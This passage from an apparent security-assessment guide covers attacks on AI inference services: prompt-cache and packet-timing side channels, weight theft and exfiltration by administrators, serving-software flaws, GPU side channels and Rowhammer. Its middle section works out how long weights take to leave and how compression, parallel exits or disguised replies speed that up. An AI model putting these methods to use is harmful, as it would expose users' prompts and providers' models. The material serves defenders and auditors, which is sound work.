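Many providers use prompt caching, which means they keep the KV cache of recent prompts for a while. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one, the server reuses the stored results and the reply starts sooner. When customers share one cache, one customer can infer from a fast start that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers controlled both the victim and attacker accounts, so no real customer's data was involved. The victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token of the reply. The researchers compared 250 of these times with 250 times for completely new prompts,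 which could not have been cached. They counted a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared at least one cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, because of an embedding model. A test on a chat model cost at most $8.44.

The researchers also measured how well an attacker could recognise a cached prompt from its timing. They used average precision, on which a perfect method scores 1 and guessing would have scored about 0.5 here. The attack scored around 0.8 against most providers. Accuracy was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens but fell towards the level of guessing as the prompts, or the part they shared, got shorter.

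Suppose a company suspects that an employee has leaked a long memo to a journalist who uses an AI service with a shared cache. The company can send the memo to the service and see whether the reply starts unusually fast, which would suggest that someone had recently sent the same text. The check wouldn't reveal who sent it or what they asked. It would fail if the journalist had typed a question above the memo, because the prompts must match from the first token.

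Reading an unknown prompt is much harder. In principle, an attacker could guess one token at a time and keep each guess that gets a fast reply. Gu and colleagues tried this and couldn't make it practical. One more cached token barely changes the response time, and a single wrong guess keeps every token after it from matching the cache. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own first attempt puts the guess in the cache. Earlier researchers did extract prompts this way, but they ran the attack locally, without network delays, and still needed more than 200 measurements per token on average.

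According to *CacheProbe* (2026), an audit of gateways between customers and model providers, an attacker can reconstruct text token by token through systematic probing. Because Gu and colleagues had difficulties on real services, an assessor should treat confirming a long, known text as demonstrated and recovering an unknown one as a possibility. Prompts built from a known template fall in between, because the attacker only has to guess the few words the customer filled in.

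The best remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. This should barely slow replies, since unrelated customers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Turning caching off also works but loses all the savings. Providers can also delay fast replies to match slow ones, which still saves computing time, but customers no longer get faster replies. Gu and colleagues told the providers about the problem in October 2024, and at least five, including OpenAI, made changes.

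Some providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI for their chat models, shared caches within each customer organisation at the time of the audit. This is usually reasonable, but if a gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account, the provider may treat those customers as a single organisation and let them share a cache.

Even when each account has its own cache, an account holder can use response times to learn about the model. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's embedding model reused the cache for prompts that began the same way but ended differently. Only one of the two common designs for such models can do that, so the timing revealed part of the model's architecture, which OpenAI had kept secret.

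None of this requires the attacker to run code on the provider's machines, unlike attacks that time the processor's own cache.

### Reading the pattern of an encrypted reply

A network observer can use only the size and timing of the packets, but needs no account with the AI service. The observer might be an internet provider, a government, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

TLS adds only a small constant to the length of a message, so if a service sends each token in its own packet, an observer can work out the length of every token from the packet sizes. In a 2024 attack, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to propose sentences whose tokens had the observed lengths. A single length rules out little, but a long sequence of lengths rules out most sentences, and assistants tend to use predictable phrases. The method recovered some replies only in part. In response, Cloudflare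 began to add a random amount of filler to each streamed token, which slightly increases traffic.

Services that send several tokens together hide the individual lengths, but *Whisper Leak*, the attack that McDonald and Bar Or developed at Microsoft, can still work against them. An observer uses it to infer whether a conversation is about a topic chosen in advance, not to recover any words.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to every model, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each reply, they recorded the packet sizes and the time between packets. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations and tested them on phrasings they had held back from training. An observer would need an ordinary account to make similar recordings for each service and topic, but wouldn't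 need one to use the attack afterward.

On the measure Gu and colleagues used, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to classify the traffic.

These scores come from a test in which almost half the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network, such conversations would be rare, so even a low false alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well an observer would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the observer could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

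That projection is weaker than it sounds. When the observer tries to catch half of the targets, the projected share of correct alarms is 100% for some models and 10.5% or less for the rest. One would expect this split from a test with only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, because a single false alarm becomes more than four when scaled up to 10,000 conversations, while the observer finds on average half of one real target. The 100% results therefore mean only that no false alarms appeared in a test too small to detect rare ones. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also point out that a real observer could collect more training data and watch the same person over many conversations, and more data improved the attack in their tests.

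They tried three defences, each on a version of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler in each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even a drop of four or five points matters when targets are rare, because false alarms then quickly outnumber real finds. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random filler probably made the attack too weak to be a practical risk, at least with current methods. Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most other models than on GPT-4o mini. Grouping doesn't guarantee protection, though, since the classifier still scored 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already sent nearly 18 tokens at a time.

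Sending equal-sized packets at a fixed rate would give stronger protection, but it uses much more bandwidth and slows the reply. A service could also wait and send the whole reply at once. This removes the packet pattern but still reveals the reply's total length and total time. Other researchers have used total time to infer, for example, a translator's target language.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. The scores for the 28 models date from before the fixes, so they don't measure how well those four companies' services resist the attack now.

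### What a defender should check

Most of these checks need only an ordinary account and a few dollars:

- Look at every field the API returns, not just the text. If it offers logprobs, find out how many tokens they cover and whether the same request can also set a bias. Look in the response headers as well: more than half of the APIs that Gu and colleagues tested returned the server's own processing time, which spares an attacker from having to allow for network delays.
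- Ask whether the prompt cache is separate for each user, shared within an organisation or shared by everyone. Then test the answer with two accounts in different organisations. If requests pass through a gateway, run the test through the gateway, because a direct test of the provider won't show how the gateway groups its customers.
- Record the traffic of your own session while the model repeats a single short word. If all the packets have the same size, the service probably adds no random filler. Where the topic of a conversation could endanger the user, ask the provider for test results as well, since filler reduces the leak without closing it.
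- Find out whether the operator adds up usage across accounts that share a payment method, a network or a style of prompt, and whether the total includes sales through cloud platforms and resellers. A limit of 100 requests a day per account still allows 25,000 accounts to collect 2.5 million answers a day.

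## What an attacker with administrator rights can do

An attacker with root access to the inference server can copy the whole weights file with an ordinary command. Deleting the file once the model has loaded wouldn't help much, because the attacker can also read the weights from main memory or, with a tampered driver, from the GPU. By comparison, recovering just one layer of a commercial model through its API took clever mathematics and, for the most expensive model tested, an estimated $8,000.

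An attacker with root can also read every prompt and reply that passes through the machine. The logs may contain old prompts, and a small change to the serving program can send a copy of each new one elsewhere, even if the provider keeps no logs.

An attacker with administrator rights can change results as well as read them. Smith and Ingram point out that such an attacker can edit a model's parameters directly, which is often more practical than calculating a deceptive input. The attacker may not need to change the model at all. To make a fraud detector ignore one account, they can add a line to the surrounding program that always approves that account. The model file stays the same, so checking only that file would not reveal the change.

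Someone who controls the hypervisor can copy the memory of a customer's virtual machine without having an account inside it, and the customer's own logs will show no login. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. Control of the scheduler is also powerful, though less obviously so. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler for containers, decides which machine runs a job and which storage the job can open. Whoever controls it can start a new job with access to the model's files, move the real job to a machine they already control, or keep it from running. An assessment that lists only the people with a root password for the inference server will miss those who control the hypervisor or the scheduler.

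### How attackers get these rights

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Insiders already have administrator rights, so they don't have to break in, and copying a model can look like routine maintenance.

An outsider with an administrator's stolen password or key has the same rights as the administrator and leaves nearly the same traces, except perhaps for an odd time or location. Requiring a hardware security key as well as a password stops many of these thefts, but it doesn't stop the employee who owns the hardware key. Programs also often log in to other programs with a single stored secret, which is why the malicious versions of LiteLLM searched for cloud credentials.

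One careless installation of a malicious package can be enough to do harm. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which attackers uploaded a package to the main public index for Python software. It had the same name as a package that PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, kept in its own index. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, which sent usernames, system settings and personal files to the attackers.

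Model files carry a similar risk. Malicious ones were still appearing on Hugging Face in early 2025, a year after the first hundred were discovered. Updating software doesn't always help. Keras, another framework, added a safe mode for loading models, but Smith and Ingram report that Keras still used its old, vulnerable code for files in an older format. They recommend checking digital signatures and testing a new model in an isolated environment before connecting it to anything important.

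If the inference server that loads such a package or file runs as root, the attacker immediately gains administrator rights. If it runs under a restricted account, the attacker can probably still read that server's weights and prompts, but needs another flaw to control the rest of the machine.

For a large provider that builds its own serving software, insiders and stolen credentials are likely the main worry. A small company that downloads models and runs them on a server it rarely updates should probably worry more about malicious files and known software flaws.

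### Flaws in serving software

A software flaw can let an outsider with only remote access take control of the server without an insider's help. Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 survey lists 45 examples, including a few repeats, in software such as PyTorch, Kubernetes and NVIDIA's drivers. Many came from memory errors or poor access control. The list is now mainly of historical interest, so an assessor should look up known flaws in the installed versions.

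*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a more recent case. Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server. One of its error messages revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton also let users name a memory area for faster data transfer, without checking that the area was theirs. An attacker without an account could combine these flaws to read and change the server's internal data, and then take over the server. They could then steal models, intercept users' data or alter replies.

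Wiz reported the problem on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, in version 25.07. According to SecurityWeek, two of the three flaws were rated "high" severity and the third "medium". Together they gave an attacker complete control, but a team that rushed only "critical" fixes could have left its server open.

Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a later Triton flaw that needed no login and, combined with others, let an attacker run code as root. GCVE's database entry *CVE-2025-23316* (2025) describes another, in the functions for managing models. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could exploit it automatically and gain total control, but knew of no real attacks at the time. The kind of gateway that vLLM's documentation recommends would have made this flaw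 much harder to reach.

A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, let a malicious customer become root on the host, then steal or alter the models and data of everyone else on it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a setup program with full rights on the host accepted settings from the customer's container. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA learned of it at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025 and published its security bulletin on 15 July.

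EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave the research computing centres in its network seven days to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the software. Centres that failed to act risked suspension. Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw, but accounts differ on which versions of the GPU Operator, a related tool for managing GPUs in clusters, are vulnerable. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) lists versions up to 25.3.0, while Wiz also includes 25.3.1, so an assessor should go by NVIDIA's own bulletin.

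Patching internet-facing machines first, as many organisations do, fails here because the attack arrives inside a container and the host may have no public address. Wiz advises cloud companies that separate customers with containers to add a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines.

Flaws also spread when developers copy code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one mistake through six projects. Each accepted messages from other machines without checking who had sent them, in the same Python format that lets some model files run malicious code. One vulnerable file in the inference framework SGLang began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM.

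| Software | Response by the time of Oligo Security's report |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Switched to a safe format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on messages in May 2025 (severity 9.3) |
| Modular's Max Server | Switched to a safe format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

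Switching from vLLM to SGLang would not have removed this flaw, because SGLang had it too. Oligo Security also found thousands of connection points of this type exposed to the internet, but it could clearly link only some of them to working inference servers. The total therefore doesn't show how many AI services an attacker could have taken over.

### The 2026 surge in known flaws

In 2026, AI tools made software flaws much easier to find. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that publicly catalogued vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year by 18 November. Google's researchers counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record. Microsoft used to publish about 100 a month. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft published 1,415 in October,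 and that attackers were known to be using only one of them at the time.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities that became known as exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so the percentage doesn't predict how many of the new ones attackers will eventually exploit. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. So far, flaws found with AI seem no more likely to be exploited than others.

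The time available for patching is harder to judge. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much the same as before, so the shorter median doesn't reflect a rise in attacks in the first few weeks. For 23% of the exploited flaws, down from 29% in 2025, attacks had begun by the day of publication, leaving defenders no time to patch first.

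A median is also a poor guide to software that attackers particularly want to break into. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch to find the flaw that was fixed. Greig describes a flaw that an AI agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

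CISA (2026) responded in June with new rules for US federal agencies. The rules rank flaws by whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions. In some cases, they must also check whether someone broke in before the patch. This check is useful for any organization, because patching doesn't remove an intruder who has already copied a password.

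Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026. After breaking into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. Before the next urgent patch, operators should make sure they can replace an inference server within three days without stopping the service.

### How long it takes to carry out the weights

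An administrator who has copied the weights still has to get them out of the building. Over a network, the time in seconds is

T = 8S / B

where S is the size in bytes and B is the speed in bits per second. The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. The table gives times for a model of one terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, and for the 810-gigabyte model mentioned earlier.

| Outbound speed | 1 TB | 810 GB |
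|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 75 days |

An attacker with administrator rights could copy the model out over a data centre's normal connection in about an hour. If the operator limits outbound traffic to 1 Mbit/s, the same theft takes three months, which gives the security team that long to notice it. Text replies are much smaller than the model, so many services can work under a fairly strict limit.

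When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced early versions of such limits for the systems that hold its weights, along with two-person approval for access to them. To estimate how long a theft would take, a customer would also need to know the permitted speed and which connections it covers.

A thief can shorten the time by compressing the weights. Models often store each parameter in 16 bits, and rounding to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The thief can also use several exits at once if the limit applies separately to each machine. With compression by a factor of c and n exits, the formula becomes

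T = 8S / (c × n × B)

If the attacker compresses the data fourfold and sends it through ten exits at once, the 93 days fall to about 2.3. A limit should therefore cover the total traffic leaving the protected area, including backups, software updates and links to other data centres.

Any limit on outbound data must be high enough to carry the service's ordinary replies. A service sending 10,000 replies at once, each at 50 tokens per second and about 4 bytes per token, needs 16 Mbit/s before protocol overhead. A thief who disguised the weights as replies and used a tenth of this capacity would need about 58 days to send 1 TB, or about two weeks with fourfold compression. The operator can watch for replies that don't look like text, but an attacker who controls the inference server can probably make them look more normal, though this would slow the transfer.

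Bandwidth limits mainly protect large models, because an attacker can send out small secrets quickly under any practical limit. A company that customises a freely downloadable model may keep its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. At 1 Mbit/s, a one-gigabyte adapter takes 2.2 hours to send, as do 250,000 prompts of 4,000 bytes each.

The limit also has to be enforced where the attacker can't change it, because someone with root access can turn off a limit enforced by the server itself. A separate network device is better if a different person administers it, and RAND recommends enforcement in hardware for protection against most state attackers. Slowing the theft helps only if someone is monitoring for it. RAND says most advanced, persistent attackers go undetected for years, so three months may be enough time for them. These measures don't stop someone who can physically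 remove a disk.

### Limiting what one administrator can do

Encryption at rest means storing the weights in encrypted form and decrypting them only for use. It protects the weights on stolen disks and forgotten backups, and it keeps them from a storage administrator who can open the files but doesn't have the key. Someone who controls the inference server can still get the weights, either by waiting for the server to decrypt them and reading them from memory, or by using the server's credentials to request the key.

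The key service should therefore belong to a different team and record every request. This is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing powers so that no one can both carry out a theft and hide it. The people who run the inference servers shouldn't be able to edit the logs, change the bandwidth limit or grant themselves access to keys. This may be impossible in a company with three engineers, in which case the assessment should list each of them as able to take the model.

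Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before anyone performs a sensitive action, such as exporting the weights. It works against a lone insider and a single stolen account. But it covers only requests that go through the approval system. Someone with root on the server may be able to copy the weights without requesting approval, and if one administrator can change the approval rules, that administrator doesn't need a second person.

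RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, because the other controls depend on knowing where the copies are. A researcher's copy on a test server can let an attacker avoid the protections on other systems. To protect against insiders, RAND also recommends regularly comparing systems with a known good version. The comparison should run from a separate machine, since an intruder who controls a server could alter a checking program on it.

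Companies can describe all these controls in a policy without having them in practice. An assessor can usually find out by asking for records or a demonstration:

| Written policy | Request | Sign that the control exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve access to weights | The last twenty requests, including refusals | Approvals arrive within seconds, or after the access |
| Duties are separate | A list of accounts that can change the servers, keys and logs | The same name appears in all three places |
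| Weights are encrypted | The key service's records for the last model restart | The key is in a file beside the weights |
| Outbound traffic is limited | A supervised attempt to send out a large dummy file | It leaves at full speed, or no one responds to the alarm |
| All copies are registered | A search of backups and test servers | The search finds copies that aren't on the list |
| Emergency access is exceptional | The dates and reasons for its use | Staff use it every week because normal approval is too slow |

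## What another tenant can read through shared hardware

Two tenants of one machine can slow each other down even when neither can read the other's files or memory. They share a limited number of cache slots, memory banks, links and counters, so when one tenant's program uses more of them, the other's waits. Operating systems and hypervisors control who can read which memory, but do little to hide how long a read takes. A tenant can therefore learn something about the other's work by timing their own.

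Delays on shared hardware can reveal a model's structure, and sometimes the text it processes. Some GPUs have also leaked data more directly, by failing to clear one user's data before the next user's program ran.

### From a delay to the size of a layer

A processor's cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data (it is unrelated to the KV cache). It is divided into groups of slots called sets, and each memory address can go into only one set. In a measurement called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills a set with their own data, lets the victim run, and then reads the data again. Data still in the cache reads quickly, so a slow read means that another program, probably the victim's, pushed it out. Repeating this produces a trace of fast and slow reads over time.

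Neural networks leave regular patterns in such a trace because they consist largely of matrix multiplications. Software libraries split a large matrix into blocks that fit the cache and load them one after another. Suppose a library loads 256 rows at a time, which anyone can learn from its source code, and the attacker sees eight loads during one layer. The matrix then has between 7 × 256 + 1 = 1,793 and 8 × 256 = 2,048 rows. Designers like round numbers, so 2,048 is the best guess. The next layer's input size must match this layer's output size, which helps the attacker check the guess.

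Cache Telepathy, an attack from 2020, used this principle against networks running on CPUs. DeepSniffer, from the same year, used machine learning to recognise a network's layers from a GPU's memory traffic. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack between tenants of one GPU, in which the attacker's programs slow the victim down. This gives the attacker more time to measure each layer. The attack reconstructed the layers of two well-known image models, but it needed NVIDIA's profiling tool, which operators can withhold from ordinary users.

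### Recognising a known model

Many deployed models are public, so an attacker often only needs to recognise which one is running, by comparing its trace with traces recorded earlier. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues) did this using time slicing, the default on NVIDIA GPUs, where programs take turns. The attack program ran an empty loop and measured how long its neighbour's turns lasted. It identified which of 20 models the neighbour was training, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false identifications) of 94%. The score fell to 86% when a fixed number of other programs were also running, and to 50% in the worst case when that number varied.

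Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's more strongly isolated form of sharing, divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own processor cores, memory and part of the cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that starting a job in one partition of an H100 GPU still slows a certain kind of memory read in the others. Language models start jobs in characteristic patterns, which also differ between reading a prompt and writing a reply. A tenant in another partition can use these patterns to identify the model and estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply.

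*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports another leak between partitions on the GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU. The partitions share a driver and a set of counters that determine when data moves from main memory to the GPU. By timing these moves, an attacker could tell 20 language models apart with an F1 score of about 94%. When the researchers recorded their reference traces at one cloud provider and tested them at another, accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% for guessing. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. That result is weaker because it comes from 20 prompts and depends on a shutdown pattern that a continuously running server might not produce.

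NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider this a security issue, partly because the leak is coarse. Nobody read a prompt this way, so that description is fair, but a customer who pays for an isolated partition may reasonably expect its neighbours not to learn which model it runs.

*Veiled Pathways* shows that the GPU's video and image units can also leak information between partitions. Separate GPUs can leak too. *NVBleed* (2025) identified a neighbour's application through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, even when the two tenants had separate virtual machines.

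Recovering a model's structure mainly makes other attacks easier. It rarely amounts to stealing the model, because layer sizes don't reveal the weights. An attacker who wants to imitate a closed model can train a copy with a similar design instead of trying many designs. Identifying the model is more useful if it is public, because the attacker can download the weights and use them to interpret other leaks.

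### Data that the GPU didn't clear

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows how useful those downloaded weights can be. On some GPUs, a new program could read what the previous one had left in local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU. The attacker needed only an ordinary account and a very short program. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run recovered about 5.5 megabytes, or about 181 megabytes over one query to a seven-billion-parameter model.

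Trail of Bits used the leftover weights to identify the public model, then looked for the hidden vector that enters its last layer. The vector was about four kilobytes long, so it fitted entirely into local memory. Multiplying it by that layer's public weights gave the next token, and repeating this recovered most of the victim's reply, with some missing, repeated or wrong words. For the demonstration, Trail of Bits had replaced one multiplication routine in the victim's software with a more typical one, so the attack would have needed some adjustment to work on the original.

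The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2023-4969. Except for AMD's, the entries below describe the situation in January 2024.

| Vendor | Status |
|---|---|
| AMD | Affected; driver updates began in May 2024 |
| Apple | Affected; the A17 and M3 chips have fixes, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Affected; firmware 2.07 fixes some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected; fixed in its 23.3 development kit |
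| NVIDIA, Arm | Told Trail of Bits that their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No leak found in testing; the company did not reply |

AMD's update protects data only if an administrator also turns on a separate operating mode, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*. The mode clears the GPU between programs and stops them from running side by side, which slows a busy shared machine. AMD was still adding fixes for some products in mid-2025. NVIDIA's status doesn't rule out every leak of this kind, since Trail of Bits cites earlier research that recovered other programs' data from NVIDIA GPUs.

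### Reading text through the CPU's cache

A model can leak text through the CPU even if it runs on a GPU. To process a token, the model first looks up that token's row in a table of numbers, and many programs for running models locally do this on the CPU. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a spy program that opens the same model file as the victim. The operating system keeps one copy of the file in memory for both, so the spy program can time its own reads to see which rows, and therefore which tokens, the victim has just used. The recovered replies had roughly one wrong character in twenty, and the prompts about one in six. Prompts are harder to recover because the model looks up all their tokens at nearly the same time, which scrambles the order in which the spy program detects them.

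The attack works only if the lookup happens on the CPU and both programs share the same copy of the table. It fails if the whole model is in GPU memory. The attacker doesn't need administrator rights or any contact with the model.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) avoided both requirements by attacking the last step, in which the CPU turns the model's tokens back into words. The attack used Prime+Probe on a cache with only 64 sets, so thousands of tokens produced similar readings, and a single reading identified its token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a language model to find plausible text that fit a whole sequence of readings.

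The spy program has to run on the same physical CPU core as the victim, which is possible because many processors run two programs at once on each core. The attacker must also first send prompts to the same server to learn the patterns. Learning them took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts, or three hours with 7,650 ordinary ones.

On general conversations, the attack recovered the meaning of the first part of the reply in 26–62% of cases, depending on the model, software and machine. The rate was 32–38% on a newer Intel processor and 30% in a live test on the AI agent OpenClaw. These rates are somewhat too high, because another language model judged success and accepted, for example, a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. Other reconstructions were word for word, so an assessor can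 expect the attack to reveal the topic fairly often and the exact text sometimes.

Disabling core sharing blocks this attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a 25–35% performance loss. Restarting the server forces the attacker to relearn the patterns, which takes only minutes if nobody notices the unusual prompts.

### Reading which experts a model uses

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small part of the network, the router, sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The router's choices depend on the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reconstructs prompts from a list of these choices but does not explain how an attacker would get the list. *MoEcho* (2025) recovered users' prompts and replies through side channels, but according to Weiss and colleagues, its variants need either GPU performance counters or memory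 shared with the victim. *GATEBLEED* (2025) identified the chosen expert every time on an Intel processor, but its model had only two experts, one much deeper than the other, so the result is weak evidence about models with many experts of equal size.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the timing of the attacker's own jobs on a shared A100 GPU. It infers whether an AI agent's hidden instructions tell it to ask the user before taking an important action or to act first. The rule affects which experts process the user's task, and therefore how long the task takes. On tasks the user had not approved, the attack picked the right rule 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker could use this to choose agents that are easier to misuse.

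The attacker had to know both possible rules, the exact tasks and their order. The victim's software also had to run each expert as a separate job, whereas faster software combines them. The attack was easy to notice because it raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Gentler probing reduced the median to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

### Whether these attacks work in a real data centre

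An attacker must first land on the right machine. If a provider places customers at random and the victim uses v of its N machines, the chance that at least one of k rentals lands beside the victim is

1 − (1 − v/N)^k

If a victim runs on 20 of 10,000 machines and placement is random, an attacker who makes 100 rentals has an 18% chance of sharing a machine with the victim, and 500 rentals raise that to 63%. Real placement isn't random, and an attacker who knows the victim's region and GPU type has fewer machines to search. Zhao, Morrison and others, cited by Jain and colleagues, concluded that cache attacks are feasible in the modern public cloud. Once they share a machine, the attacker still has to recognise the victim, and a model's timing pattern helps with that.

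Large models are probably the safest from other tenants. One that fills sixteen GPUs usually takes up whole machines, leaving no room for anyone else. Small models are more exposed, because sharing a GPU saves the most money when a model needs only part of it.

Busy servers are also harder to spy on. Fu and colleagues sent the agent one request at a time, with no third tenant on the GPU. When a server batches several users' requests, a delay no longer comes from a single request. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. The attacker and the victim had separate GPUs in one server. The victim's model kept some of its data in the server's main memory, and its traffic there slowed the attacker's reads. When requests were a few seconds apart and the researchers had fixed the reply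 lengths, the attacker could rank replies by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). When the model chose where to stop, the correlation was 0.71–0.80.

The full attack worked in only six of nine fresh runs. The detector found only two separate replies among sixty when requests ran two at a time. The attacker did no better than chance against vLLM with a common caching add-on, whose memory traffic comes in short bursts.

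Disabling performance counters is worthwhile, but it stops mainly the older attacks. Kim, Fu, Song and their colleagues all managed without them.

### Choosing how to share, and checking it

| Arrangement | What neighbours still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The whole GPU, in turns | Programs wait for each other |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | The whole GPU, at the same time | One program's crash can stop the rest |
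| Hardware partitions (MIG) | The driver, some counters, video units | Fixed sizes, so some capacity may sit idle |
| A whole GPU | The host's CPU and main memory, sometimes GPU links | The customer pays for the GPU even when it is idle |
| A whole host | The data centre's network and storage | The customer pays for every GPU in it |

Time slicing and MPS suit programs that belong to one customer. The hardware vendor Colfax points out that both require the programs to run under the same operating system, and that one program's failure can crash another. MPS also doesn't remove the timing leak. When Kim and colleagues used their method to identify websites in a neighbour's browser, it was about as accurate with MPS (94%) as without it (92%).

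Partitions stop some attacks completely. Fu and colleagues detected nothing from a neighbouring partition or from another GPU. Attacks on partitions have so far revealed which model is running and the length of its text, which many services can tolerate. If those details must stay secret, or if the operator can't keep the driver up to date, giving each tenant a whole GPU is safer.

When a tenant has a whole GPU, the remaining leak depends on which main memory the tenants use. Large servers often have two processors, each with its own memory controller. In tests by Song and colleagues, a victim on the same controller delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller delayed them by 0.3 nanoseconds. A provider can therefore nearly eliminate this leak by placing tenants on different controllers, without giving either a whole host.

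A customer can partly check from inside the system whether and how a GPU is shared. The list of GPUs normally shows a partition under a name such as "3g.40gb", with less memory than the full card. A time-sliced GPU may look like a whole one, but a short job repeated over several days will sometimes take much longer if a neighbour is busy. Steady times are weak evidence that the GPU is unshared, because the neighbour may be idle, and the hypervisor controls what a virtual machine can see. The customer should therefore ask the provider to name the sharing mode in the contract and to show placement records for a sample of dates, including which other customers' jobs, if any, ran on the same host. The provider can hide those customers' names. The customer should pay particular attention to restarts and moves to other machines, since a service that begins on its own host may not stay there.

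## What another tenant can change by flipping bits

On some GPUs, a tenant can use a technique called Rowhammer to change data that they have no permission to write. Researchers have used it against ordinary computer memory for about a decade. In 2025, a group at the University of Toronto used it to ruin the accuracy of models on an NVIDIA GPU. By August 2026, the group could take over the whole machine, even with NVIDIA's recommended defence turned on.

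### How reading one row damages the next

DRAM, the usual type of memory in computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows, and after enough activations a cell there holds the wrong value. An attacker who repeatedly reads their own rows may therefore change a bit in a row that belongs to another tenant.

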